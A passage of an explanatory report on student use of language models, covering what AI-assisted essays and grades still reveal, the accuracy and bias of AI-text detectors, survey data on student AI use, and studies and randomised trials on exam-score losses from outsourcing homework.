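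If a model raises that 20% to 85%, the same 54 students still write a good essay, but so do 34 others, and the chance falls to 54/88, or 61%. The marker then learns almost nothing new about the student from the essay. The middle row of the table assumes that only half of the students who don't understand use a model.

| Good essays among students who do not understand | Chance of understanding after a good essay | Chance after a weak essay |
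|---|---|---|
| 20% (no model) | 87% | 16% |
| 52.5% (half use a model) | 72% | 24% |
| 85% (model help throughout) | 61% | 50% |

A weak essay used to be strong evidence that the student did not understand, but in the bottom row it is just as likely to come from a student who did, because so few students of either kind hand one in.

The result depends on how much more often students who understand write good essays than students who do not. That ratio was 90 to 20, or 4.5, before language models, and is 90 to 85, or about 1.06, with their help. Setting more essays hardly helps when the ratio is so close to 1. Ten good essays, each treated as separate evidence, would raise the chance that a student understands to 73%, less than one good essay did before models. Even 73% is optimistic, because a student who used a model for the first essay will probably use it for the rest.

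The 85% is invented, and the true figure depends on the task and on how many students use a model. Real grades can show a similar gap. The Decoder reported that an economics class at Brown University averaged 96% on a take-home midterm and 48% on the supervised final, though finals are often harder.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. The quality of these essays also rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, mostly through better grammar, style and clarity, with smaller gains in substance. Admissions officers now have less reason to take clean prose as a sign of a capable writer.

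A good unsupervised essay still shows that the student can obtain a good essay with whatever help is available. Some employers may want that ability, but it is different from understanding bonds.

### Can teachers tell?

Most studies find that markers do only a little better than guessing when they try to pick out essays that models wrote, so they can't reliably set those essays aside and trust the rest. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 medical educators each read four reflections on clinical placements and judged whether a student or AI had written each one. On average they got about 2.7 of the four right, compared with 2 expected from guessing. Those who saw only AI reflections did worst.

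Some teachers seem to expect models to write well. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study in which practising teachers often mistook weak ChatGPT texts for students' own work. Clumsy prose therefore doesn't prove that a student wrote the text.

Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". The study used labels from GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, as the correct answers. The officers' ratings had an AUC of 0.70, which is the chance that they would give a randomly chosen AI essay a higher AI rating than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. GPTZero also labeled as AI about two-thirds of the essays the officers thought were by AI.

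The officers also gave lower quality scores to essays they suspected of being AI-written. This held after Isley and colleagues adjusted for the essay's measured quality and for whether the detector classified it as AI-written. An honest applicant whose prose sounds like a model's may therefore lose marks without being accused.

*Beyond Detection* (2026) reports a study with a far better result than these. Five people who regularly used models for writing judged 300 non-fiction articles, and their majority verdict was wrong only once. Experience with models evidently helps, and universities could train markers. But the study used articles instead of coursework, and the models dated from 2024 or earlier. The near-perfect score also came from combining five judgments, and no department can spare five expert readers for every essay.

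### What detection software gets right and wrong

Some AI detectors look for the predictable wording typical of language models. Others are trained on large collections of human and machine writing to tell the two apart. Both produce a verdict or a score. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that an AI detector, unlike a plagiarism checker, cannot point to a copied source.

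Measures of predictability can be unfair to people writing in a second language, who tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors attributed 61.3% of the essays to AI, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which recounts the study, cautions that these figures may not hold for current systems.

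More recent results depend heavily on which detector is used. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT existed, so every positive result was false. One detector flagged none of the manuscripts and another flagged all. After professional editors polished the English, false positives rose from 25% to 32% for one detector and fell from 17% to 8% for another, though the author and content were the same. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The study also did not test the commercial detectors that many universities buy.

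Isley and colleagues provide better evidence about one of those products, GPTZero. It flagged virtually none of the admissions essays from the three cycles before ChatGPT was released, and they found no sign that it falsely flagged international applicants or people who had submitted English test scores more often than others. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, says it found more false positives for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, but a bond paragraph would be that short.

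Many detectors are therefore biased against non-native writers, including most of those that Liang and colleagues tested, but the best current ones may not be. Autistic students may face a similar risk, though *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* finds only anecdotal evidence of it so far.

Developers who keep a detector's false-positive rate low, to avoid accusing honest writers, let more AI text through. Isley and colleagues think their count is probably too low for this reason. By that count, 56% of applicants in the latest cycle submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme forbade it.

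*Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that detectors did well on texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, and worse when a model had revised a person's draft. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 64–80% of published abstracts that a model had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%.

Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the course's rules. If a course forbids any use of a model, the flags are correct. But many courses allow help with grammar, and in those courses a student who wrote the argument and had a model correct the English could receive the same flag as a student who wrote nothing.

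### Sixteen honest students

Even a low error rate produces false accusations when most students are honest. Suppose, for illustration, that a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector and that language models wrote 200 of them. Suppose also that the detector catches 60% of those 200 and wrongly flags 2% of the honest essays.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model wrote it | 120 | 80 | 200 |
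| The student wrote it | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 136 | 864 | 1,000 |

Of the 136 flagged students, 16, or about 12%, are innocent. A misconduct panel that treated every flag as proof would wrongly convict all 16. The 2% in the detector's specification is also correct, but it is the wrongly flagged students as a share of all honest students, rather than of all flagged students.

The share of flagged students who are innocent rises as cheating becomes rarer. If models had written only 50 of the 1,000 essays, the detector would flag 30 of them and 19 honest essays, so 39% of the flagged students would be innocent. The risk also builds up over a degree. An honest student who submits 40 essays, with a 2% risk each time, has a 55% chance of at least one false flag.

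That last figure is right only if the errors are random. If the detector reacts to a student's style, it will wrongly flag the same students repeatedly. Suppose second-language writers submitted 100 of the 800 honest essays and the detector flagged 10% of theirs, against 2% for everyone else. They would have written an eighth of the honest essays but received 10 of the 24 false flags.

A tutor can easily read a score such as "98% AI-generated" as a 98% chance that the student cheated. *Who Wrote This?* points out that it might instead describe the fraction of the text that resembles AI writing. Neither reading accounts for how many students in the class used a model. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* warns that a single percentage in a detection report can change how a teacher reads an essay, so a second look at the essay may not be an independent check.

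Jisc (2025), a British body that advises colleges and universities on technology, says that opinion has moved decisively away from automated detection and that many assignments now rely on human judgment alone. The studies of teachers suggest that this is worse. The MIT committee calls detection software "quite unreliable" and reports that students fear false accusations. "Quite unreliable" seems too harsh for the best tools when a text is entirely by a person or entirely by a model. But HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* makes the more modest demand that universities stop using detection as the primary evidence in misconduct cases until somebody has independently validated the tools. With 16 innocent students among 136, that is reasonable even if the software works as advertised.

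Detection could still make grades somewhat more informative, depending on who uses models. Suppose that in the class where 60% understand bond pricing, all the students who don't understand it use a model and nobody else does. With the same detector, a student whose good essay isn't flagged has an 80% chance of understanding the subject, compared with 61% when nobody checks. If the students who do understand use models just as much, the detector removes the same proportion of good essays from both groups, and the figure stays at 61%.

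## How do students use models, and what has happened to their exam results?

Almost every student in the UK uses models, which affects what a tutor can infer from an unflagged essay. In December 2025, pollsters questioned 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for HEPI, a British think tank. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 94% had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that.

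### From explanation to finished text

The 94% includes both students who asked a model what a word meant and students who handed in an essay it wrote. The pollsters also asked students which uses they had ever tried and which they considered acceptable.

| Use in preparing assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
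| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Searching the internet | 36% | 39% |
| Generating text, then editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Generating text and editing it with a digital tool | 17% | 22% |
| Making visual aids, audio or other media | 13% | 18% |
| Including generated text directly | 12% | 15% |

Students could tick several rows, so the share who had a model write some of their text is between 25% and 54%. It would be 54% only if nobody ticked more than one of the three rows about generated text. The bottom row has grown fastest, from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% now. Because the question was about what students had *ever* done, a student who pasted in one paragraph once counts the same as one who does it every week.

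Psychologists call passing mental work to a tool cognitive offloading, and outsourcing is its extreme form. The table's rows run roughly from mild offloading to outsourcing, but they don't reliably show what work a student skipped, because that also depends on the assignment. A student who asks a model to explain discounting and then works out alone why bond prices fall has had some tutoring. But if the assignment is to explain why bond prices fall, a student who asks a model for that explanation is asking for the answer.

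American evidence is similar. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, a column by the education reporter Jill Barshay, describes a recent survey by the research organisation RAND in which more students than before admitted using AI for schoolwork, while also worrying that it was weakening their critical thinking. Barshay adds that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers and offload cognitive work. Developers can study students' conversations directly, so they don't have to rely on students' memory or honesty. But they see only their own product's users, and they usually can't tell what the assignment was or what the student handed in.

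Students do not always answer surveys about cheating candidly. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) review the survey evidence in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* and find it hard to reconcile with what students appear to do. In two studies, high-school students reported cheating about as often after ChatGPT's release as before it. Surveys designed to make it easier to admit cheating found that 20% to 34% of college students had used AI to cheat. Rismanchian also worked on an earlier, smaller study, which examined the behaviour and writing of 70 undergraduates in a philosophy course. A fifth relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment, and more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

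Some of those denials may have been true, because the researchers may have misclassified some students. Even so, the true share of students who included generated text directly is probably higher than the 12% who told the HEPI pollsters they had.

### Better marks in less time

The most common reasons British students gave for using AI were to improve the quality of their work (47%) and to save time (45%). Some wanted instant support (38%) or help outside normal study hours (28%). Only 19% said they learned more with AI than without it, while 20% said they would learn more without it and gave this as a reason to use it less.

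In written comments, some students said a model helped them finish tasks they could not otherwise have finished on time, and others said they used the hours they saved to see friends. These are sensible reasons for finishing a chore faster, but a student with three deadlines in a week may not consider whether an assignment was set as practice.

The rules don't settle when students should use AI. No more than 58% of students approved of any use in the table, and slightly more than a third said their university encouraged them to use AI, while about as many said it did not. Stephenson and Armstrong point out that some courses now require students to use AI, so a student may have to use a model in one course and avoid it in another. Fear of being accused of cheating still puts off 42% of students, down from 53% a year earlier, and bans or discouragement put off 21%, down from 31%.

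Only 14% of students said they used AI because others did, but some who avoided it resented the results. "They're scoring higher for not even doing their own work," one wrote of classmates who used AI in essays. Overall, 42% of students agreed that AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, though only 25% of those in the arts and humanities did. A student who believes this has to choose between using AI and doing more work for a lower mark. The better marks come within days, while any loss of learning may not show until an exam months later.

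### Thirty months in a Chinese county

To test whether that loss occurs, researchers need exam results from before and after students started using models. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses such results for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The data cover 30 months from September 2022. The schools set monthly closed-book exams in every main subject, and the local education bureau also had homework scores for most of the students. Students collected and submitted their weekend homework through a digital platform, which recorded how long each assignment took.

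In June 2025 the bureau asked the students when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey. They mostly used Chinese products such as Doubao and DeepSeek, which they chose themselves.

Strömberg and colleagues used these staggered starting dates to make what economists call a difference-in-differences comparison. For students who first used a model in month *g*, the estimated effect in a later month *t* is

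effect(g, t) = (adopters' average in t − adopters' average in g−1) − (never-adopters' average in t − never-adopters' average in g−1)

If the average score of students who started using AI in January 2025 fell from 100 in December to 83 in June, while the average of students who never adopted it fell from 100 to 99, the estimated effect for June would be −17 − (−1) = −16. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected everybody, such as a hard exam. Strömberg and colleagues then averaged the effects across all starting months by time since adoption. The method assumes that, without AI, the adopters' scores would have moved in parallel with those of the never-adopters.

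The effects grew for about six months and then levelled off. Each score in the table is a percentage of the average score among students who had not yet adopted AI.

| Outcome | Effect of adoption | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | 6–10 months after starting |
| Time per homework assignment | −19 minutes, from about 64 | 6–10 months after starting |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% | 6–10 months after starting |
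| High-school entrance exam | −7% | Average for all adopters |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | Two years or more after starting |
| College entrance exam | −7% | Average for all adopters |
| College entrance exam | −18% | Two years or more after starting |

In the homework rows, adopters got higher marks for about 30% less time, so a diligent classmate might feel cheated. The exam rows show adopters' results when they had to work alone.

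Press reports have tended to quote the 18% and 24% figures, but these apply only to the earliest adopters. The average loss on the entrance exams was only 7%, because those exams cover several years and students who started using a model a few months beforehand had already learned most of the syllabus. Monthly exams test recent material, so a student who stops doing homework in January does worse on them by spring. The estimates for two years or more are also less certain than the monthly ones, because few students had started by the middle of 2023 and each student sat an entrance exam only once or twice in the period.

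Monthly exam scores fell more among students who used AI more, by 5% for those who reported using it for up to an hour a week and by 30% for those who reported five hours or more. Scores fell by an average of 27% in social science subjects, 22% in science and maths, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. They fell more among students who had been in the top third before AI than among those in the bottom third (24% against 16%), perhaps because the top students had been getting more out of their homework. Younger students' scores also fell more than those of older students, who had more supervised work, according to their teachers.

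The penalty may be shrinking. Five months after starting, students in early 2023 had lost about 25%, compared with about 16% for those who reached that point in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers are adapting.

### Could something else have lowered the scores?

Students recalled when they had started using AI, although teachers told them to check when they had registered their accounts. If many had given dates that were too late, their scores would have begun to fall before those dates, and there is no sign of this. Dates that were too early would make the decline look more gradual than it was, but would not change its eventual size. Some students may also have hidden their AI use from a survey that came through their teachers, which would place them among the never-adopters and make the effect look smaller.

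As far as the records show, students in this county who never used language models were mostly similar to the 80% who did. Before adoption, the two groups' exam averages differed by about 0.2% and had been moving in parallel, and their family backgrounds were similar. This similarity matters because students who avoid such a widely used technology could easily be unusual in other ways.

The records don't cover everything that changed in a student's life. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, the economist Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who migrate for work. Children they leave behind often do much worse at school, and some might turn to AI at the same time because nobody is at home to help. The estimated effect of AI would then include the effect of the parents' absence. Strömberg and colleagues reply that scores almost never fell by 20% in six months without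 AI, and that this happened to only five students. Such shocks therefore can't be the whole explanation, but they could still account for a few of the 20 points. Demombynes accepts this, and thinks the true effect may be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

Demombynes also remarks on the size of the effect. The 20% fall equals 1.4 SD, which is enormous for education research. For comparison, Demombynes cites a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Strömberg and colleagues averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects, and an average varies less from student to student than a single subject does. If *k* subjects each have a standard deviation of σ, and any two have a correlation of ρ, then

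SD of the average = σ √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k]

In this county the SD of the average was about half that of a single subject, so the same fall looks about twice as large in SD units. The fall in maths alone was still very large, at 22%, or 0.84 SD.

With eight subjects, the formula implies a correlation between subjects of only about 0.14 if the average varies half as much as a single subject. That is much lower than normal, because students who do well in one school subject usually do well in others. Unreliable monthly tests might partly explain the discrepancy. Other researchers should check it, because the argument that 20% falls almost never happen without AI also depends on scores varying so little. Until they do, the percentages are a safer guide to the size of the effect than the SDs.

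Teachers wrote the monthly exams and might have changed them as more of their students used AI, so Strömberg and colleagues also looked at exams that were the same across the county. They found a fall of about 23% on those exams. They also found no sign that students who never adopted AI did worse in classes with more AI users.

None of these checks can show whether the same thing happens elsewhere. The county's income per head is slightly below $6,000, its classes have 50 to 60 students, and schooling there is geared towards two entrance exams. But AI use is not unique to the county, since 84% of American upper-secondary students reported using generative AI for schoolwork in 2025. The fall in exam scores is also close to the 17% drop that a randomised trial found in Turkish maths classes.

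### Homework in under 50 minutes

Students who did not use AI rarely finished an assignment in less than 50 minutes. Strömberg and colleagues therefore counted AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing their homework, and those who took less than 45 as outsourcing it fully. By this measure, 81% of users were outsourcing after more than five months, and 50% were doing so fully. (The 81% is a share of established users. It only happens to resemble the 80% of all students who had adopted AI.)

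The students who finished fastest had very high homework scores and very low exam scores. Their homework scores were about what the AI products got on similar problems. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores. A teacher who used homework marks to decide who needed help would have picked the wrong students.

AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time, and any losses were small. Their homework scores were higher, so they were probably using AI for homework. They had been about average before they adopted AI.

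Strömberg and colleagues sorted the students by how long they spent on homework after they started using AI, so the data can't show that AI does no harm as long as students put in the time. A student who loses interest in school will rush the homework and do badly in the exam, with or without a model. The slower users may have had stricter parents, or a better idea of how to learn from a model. Similar earlier scores make it less likely that the slower users were abler, but they don't rule out differences that arose later. Strömberg and colleagues say that the link between homework time and exam scores is not causal, and that forcing students to spend longer might not restore what they had lost.

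Adopters' exam scores fell by 20%, even though they saved only about 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week on their main homework, or 5% to 6% of their total study time. One possible explanation is that homework teaches more per hour than other studying, because students have to retrieve and apply what they know. Students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource smaller tasks too, and they may follow less in class when each lesson builds on the last.

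Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the slower users' results. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay on the study, disputes a suggestion in The Economist that AI can boost learning for those who use it intelligently. One of the study's charts shows a jump in exam scores among AI users who spent at least 75 minutes on homework, but David Strömberg told the essayist by email that this group consisted of 20 students, each in a single month. The essay is right that so small a group proves nothing about intelligent use. But it is wrong to say that half of *all* students had fully outsourced their homework. That figure refers to established users, so the share of all students could be at most about 40%.

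There were several reasons nobody stepped in. Most students had started using language models only recently, so the county's average exam score had dropped by only 3.4% by June 2024, though it was down 9.9% a year later. Teachers usually saw results in just one subject, where a 20% fall is less unusual. Students and parents saw the whole decline, but it was gradual, and homework marks were improving at the same time.

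### Word problems and graphs

The Chinese county study relied on students to report when they started using AI. Rismanchian and colleagues avoided self-reports by comparing two kinds of maths problem on ALEKS, an online learning platform that more than four million students use each year. Students can copy a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. Graphing problems are harder to do with a chatbot because students have to read a plot and then move points or lines on the screen.

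If students had merely become faster or lazier, both kinds of problem should have been affected. Rismanchian and colleagues took 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025 and fitted

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (word problem) × (quarters since ChatGPT)

The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter effect accounts for anything that changed for both kinds of problem at once. The coefficient β then measures how time spent on word problems changed, relative to graphing problems, with each quarter after ChatGPT's release. For college students it was −0.0284, or about 2.8% less time per quarter, which compounds to a 27% reduction over eleven quarters. High-school students spent 31% less time and middle-school students 9% less, while fifth-graders showed no detectable change. This age pattern is what AI use would produce, because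 older students do more of their work alone.

Comparing supervised and unsupervised tests provides stronger evidence. More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to place new students in maths courses, and some students take it under supervision while others take it at home. The time students spent on word problems relative to graphing problems fell by about 12% at home but did not change under supervision.

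Students often practise on the platform after a first attempt and then take the test again. The software normally tailors questions to each student, so Rismanchian and colleagues measured retention using extra questions that it had assigned at random. They had 6,698 answers to these questions from supervised tests and 3,223 from unsupervised ones. After eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graphing problem, had fallen by 25% in supervised tests and risen by 85% in unsupervised ones.

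Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a 25% fall in the odds lowers the chance of a right answer by less than 25%. A student with an 80% chance has odds of 4. For the same kind of student, the 25% fall in the test centre would give odds of 3, or a 75% chance, and the 85% rise at home would give odds of 7.4, or an 88% chance.

FutureEd describes a much larger drop in correct answers under supervision, from about 80% to 60%, and equates this with a 25% reduction in the odds. The two figures don't match, because a fall from 80% to 60% would cut the odds by more than 60%. Rismanchian and colleagues do report a 25% reduction, but their estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.56 to 0.98, so a student who started at 80% might have dropped to 69% or barely at all.

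The evidence that students changed their behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they learned less. The evidence on behaviour draws on millions of timings, and the difference between supervised and unsupervised tests is hard to explain without AI. The retention result is based on a few thousand answers to 66 questions. Rismanchian and colleagues also did not follow individual students from practice to test. The practice times and test results come from different groups, and nobody observed whether a given student used a model.

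Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could have lowered supervised scores while raising unsupervised ones, but the two changes could have separate causes. Students using a model during the test would explain the rise at home, whatever they had learned beforehand. Weaker reading might partly explain the fall under supervision, and would hurt performance on word problems more than on graphs. Lost practice is still the more likely explanation for the fall, because students were spending less time practising word problems over the same period.

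Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though the company has no obvious interest in showing that practice on its own platform teaches less than it used to. The comparison will become harder to repeat as AI agents get better at graphing problems.

### More As where homework counts

If coursework marks rise while unaided performance falls, grades should rise most in courses where coursework counts most. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) looked for this pattern in more than 500,000 grades from a large research university between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades in courses with more writing, coding and other work that AI can do rose by 13 percentage points, or about 30% from 2022. This implies a rise from roughly 43% to 56%.

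Grades can rise because students learn more or because lecturers become more generous. Chirikov found larger increases in courses where homework carried more weight, which fits neither explanation well. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* reports that in-person exams at the university, which is in Texas, did not show the same degree of inflation. NDTV's *University of California study finds more A grades since ChatGPT's 2022 launch* reports that grades in AI-exposed courses and other courses had followed similar trends before 2022. A-minus and B-plus grades became less common, so some students who would once have just missed an A now get one, and employers have a harder time telling them from students who would have earned it anyway.

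Grades may have risen less at other universities. A similar comparison, with 138,386 students at a large public university in the American Midwest, found increases of only 0.010 to 0.071 grade points, depending on how the analysis allowed for the pandemic. Many lecturers marked more leniently in 2020 and 2021, so the choice of baseline can determine whether an analysis finds a small effect. The Texas increase of 0.12 points in courses with a lot of homework is also modest on a four-point scale.

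Average grades may hardly change if a model helps one student while another loses marks in the final exam. A department could learn more by comparing each student's coursework and supervised exam marks, and checking whether the gap between them has widened since 2022.

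## Does using a model make students learn less?

The Chinese and ALEKS data can't settle whether using a model makes students learn less, because nobody assigned students to use a model or to do without one. In a randomised trial, researchers assign students by lottery to practise with or without a model, then give everyone the same test unaided. If the groups are large, they should be about equally able and diligent at the start, so a clear gap in the test scores must come from how they practised.

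The results are mixed. In four studies, people did worse alone after practising with a model that gave answers. The participants were high-school maths students in Turkey (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*), American adults recruited online (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*), programmers (Shen and Tamkin, 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) and analytics students at Chinese universities (Li, Liu and Ye, 2026, *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?*). The essay *The Answer Machine* reviews the last of these studies in detail. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont did better.

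| Trial | Participants | What the model could do | Comparison group | With the model | Unaided, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Nearly 1,000 school students in all, maths | Answer anything | No model | Practice marks up 48% | Exam marks down 17% |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Same trial | Give hints | No model | Practice marks up 127% | Exam marks about level |
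| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 305 adults, fractions | Give the answer on request | No help | More problems solved | 57% solved, against 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults, fractions | Give the answer on request | Three worked examples | More problems solved | 71% solved, against 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 168 adults, reading | Give the answer on request | General test tips | More problems solved | 76% solved, against 89% |
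| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, new software library | Write the code on request | Documentation and web search | No significant time saved | Quiz score 50%, against 67% |
| Li, Liu and Ye, ordinary ChatGPT | 583 students in all, analytics | Answer anything | Search engine | Practice up 7.1 points | Exam down 4.2 points |
| Li, Liu and Ye, guided version | Same trial | Guide, but withhold the final answer | Search engine | 49% more time per problem than with ordinary ChatGPT | Exam up 9.2 points |
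| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates, unfamiliar technical topics | Answer anything | The web without AI | Essay quality up 0.34 SD | Test up 0.28 SD at once, 0.21 SD a week later |

### Copying wrong answers in Turkey

The open chatbot in the Turkish trial worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The tutor ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints designed by teachers. Most students with the open chatbot went straight for the solution. *The Wrong Test* (Cardoso-Silva, 2026), an essay by a lecturer at the London School of Economics, reports that these students asked for the answer at least once in 95% of conversations.

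GPT-4 got only 51% of the problems right, making logical errors on 42% and arithmetic errors on 8%. Students who followed the working would catch arithmetic errors more easily than logical ones. Both kinds of error lowered practice marks by similar amounts, so students were evidently copying without checking.

The tutor's better record may not be entirely due to its hints. According to The Hechinger Report, the researchers had also given it the correct solutions, while the other students used an open chatbot that was wrong half the time. Current models rarely get school maths wrong, so an open chatbot would no longer have that disadvantage, but copying from it would also give students more correct answers.

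The tutor more than doubled practice marks, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had never had a model. Compared with those students, Contractor and Reyes put the exam differences at −0.01 SD for the tutor and −0.19 SD for the open chatbot, so the tutor prevented the loss seen with the chatbot. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought the tutor was a great success.

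The 17% fall is far smaller than the 20% fall in the Chinese county when measured in SDs (0.19 against 1.4), although the percentages are similar. The SD of the Turkish exam scores was about 28 points out of 100, so 0.19 SD is roughly 5 points, from an implied average of about 31.

### Skipped problems

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Partway through a session of about 15 minutes, they removed the model without warning, leaving participants to work on the last three problems without it.

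Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay was fixed, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a sign of giving up. In the first experiment, people who had lost access to the model skipped 20% of the last three problems, compared with 11% in the comparison group. The figures were 10% and 7% in the second experiment, a difference that could be due to chance, and 8% and 1% in the reading experiment.

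These skips explain much of the drop in scores. In the first experiment, the group with the model failed to solve 43% of the final problems, compared with 26% for the comparison group. Skips accounted for 9 points of that 17-point gap and wrong answers for 8. The split was also about even in the other two experiments. Roughly half of the apparent loss of ability may therefore be a drop in willingness to try, though people would have got some of the skipped problems wrong anyway.

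The 17-point gap is also an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check. These rules removed 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the group with the model, because weak participants could get their three answers from GPT-5. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before practice began, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

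Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels tedious. People who never struggle also don't find out what they can do. Alternatively, the participants, who were paid a flat fee, may simply have resented losing a tool halfway through. The comparison groups in the second and third experiments lost something too, but only a sidebar of worked examples or tips. Students facing an exam that counts might try harder, and nobody tested these participants again the next day.

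### Programmers and analytics students

Most of the 52 programmers were junior engineers who used Python every week, according to InfoQ (2026). None knew Trio, the library they had to learn. They programmed for 35 minutes and then took a 25-minute quiz without help, according to Anthropic, which employed the researchers. The assistant, built on GPT-4o, could write correct code on request.

The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a programmer needs to check model-written code. The Decoder reported that the group with the assistant scored "17 percent worse", but the difference is about 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the comparison group's score. The estimate is also imprecise because each group had only 26 people. Engineer's Codex quotes an effect of 0.74 SD, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3.

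Li, Liu and Ye tested hints more cleanly than the Turkish trial did, because they changed little except the instructions. Both versions ran on GPT-4, but the guided one had a prompt of about 200 words with instructions to break the problem down, supply background knowledge and leave the final answer to the student. If a student asked about the two-year and thirty-year bonds, ordinary ChatGPT would explain why the thirty-year bond falls further, while the guided version might ask which bondholder is stuck with the old payments for longer.

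On a pencil-and-paper exam, students who had practised with the guided version scored 13.4 points higher than those who had used ordinary ChatGPT, and they still had an advantage weeks later. Each extra minute students spent on a practice problem was associated with 4.3 more exam points in the guided group but no gain in the ordinary ChatGPT group. Students chose how long to spend, so motivation may explain part of that difference. Students who already knew more about the subject gained more from the guidance, perhaps because beginners can't do much with a hint.

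In surveys, students rated the guided version as more useful, but they used the ordinary one 12.9% more often. A university that offers a guided tutor like this alongside ordinary ChatGPT shouldn't expect students to choose the tutor when a deadline is close.

### An ordinary chatbot that helped

Contractor and Reyes gave students 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use ChatGPT, and about 70% of those did. Everybody then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. A week later they came back for a ten-question test and another essay, again without help.

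The tests were short, so the gains look smaller when counted in questions. The immediate gain of 0.28 SD is a little over a third of a question on a five-question test. The later gain is about 0.4 of a question on a ten-question test, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.44 SD, so the true gain may be zero. Graders also rated the ChatGPT group's unaided essays from the second session 0.24 SD higher, which gives some support for a gain, but that estimate is about as uncertain.

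Some students cheated on the first test, more of them in the group that had used ChatGPT. Proctors caught about 3% of the comparison group breaking the rules, and the rate was 5.6 percentage points higher in the ChatGPT group. In a later survey, 1% of the comparison group admitted using unauthorised help, and the share was 9.6 points higher in the ChatGPT group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for 17% to 22% of the immediate gain. The gain falls to 0.15 SD when they exclude students who confessed, but excluding people for what they did after the lottery can also distort the comparison. They found no rule-breaking in the second session, so cheating is less of a concern for the later result.

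The estimates have also changed between drafts. In March 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported test gains of 0.25 SD immediately and 0.27 SD a week later among 210 students, but graders' scores for the first essays showed no measurable improvement. By October, the reported improvement in those scores was 0.34 SD. The test results stayed positive, but the exact figures depend on choices in the analysis.

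Chat logs showed that 61% of the students who used the model worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. The students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted essays that graders rated 1.50 SD above the comparison group's. A week later, writing alone, the same students scored 0.14 SD below that group. One would expect this drop if the first essays had overstated their ability, but there were only seven of these students.

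### Tutors built to teach

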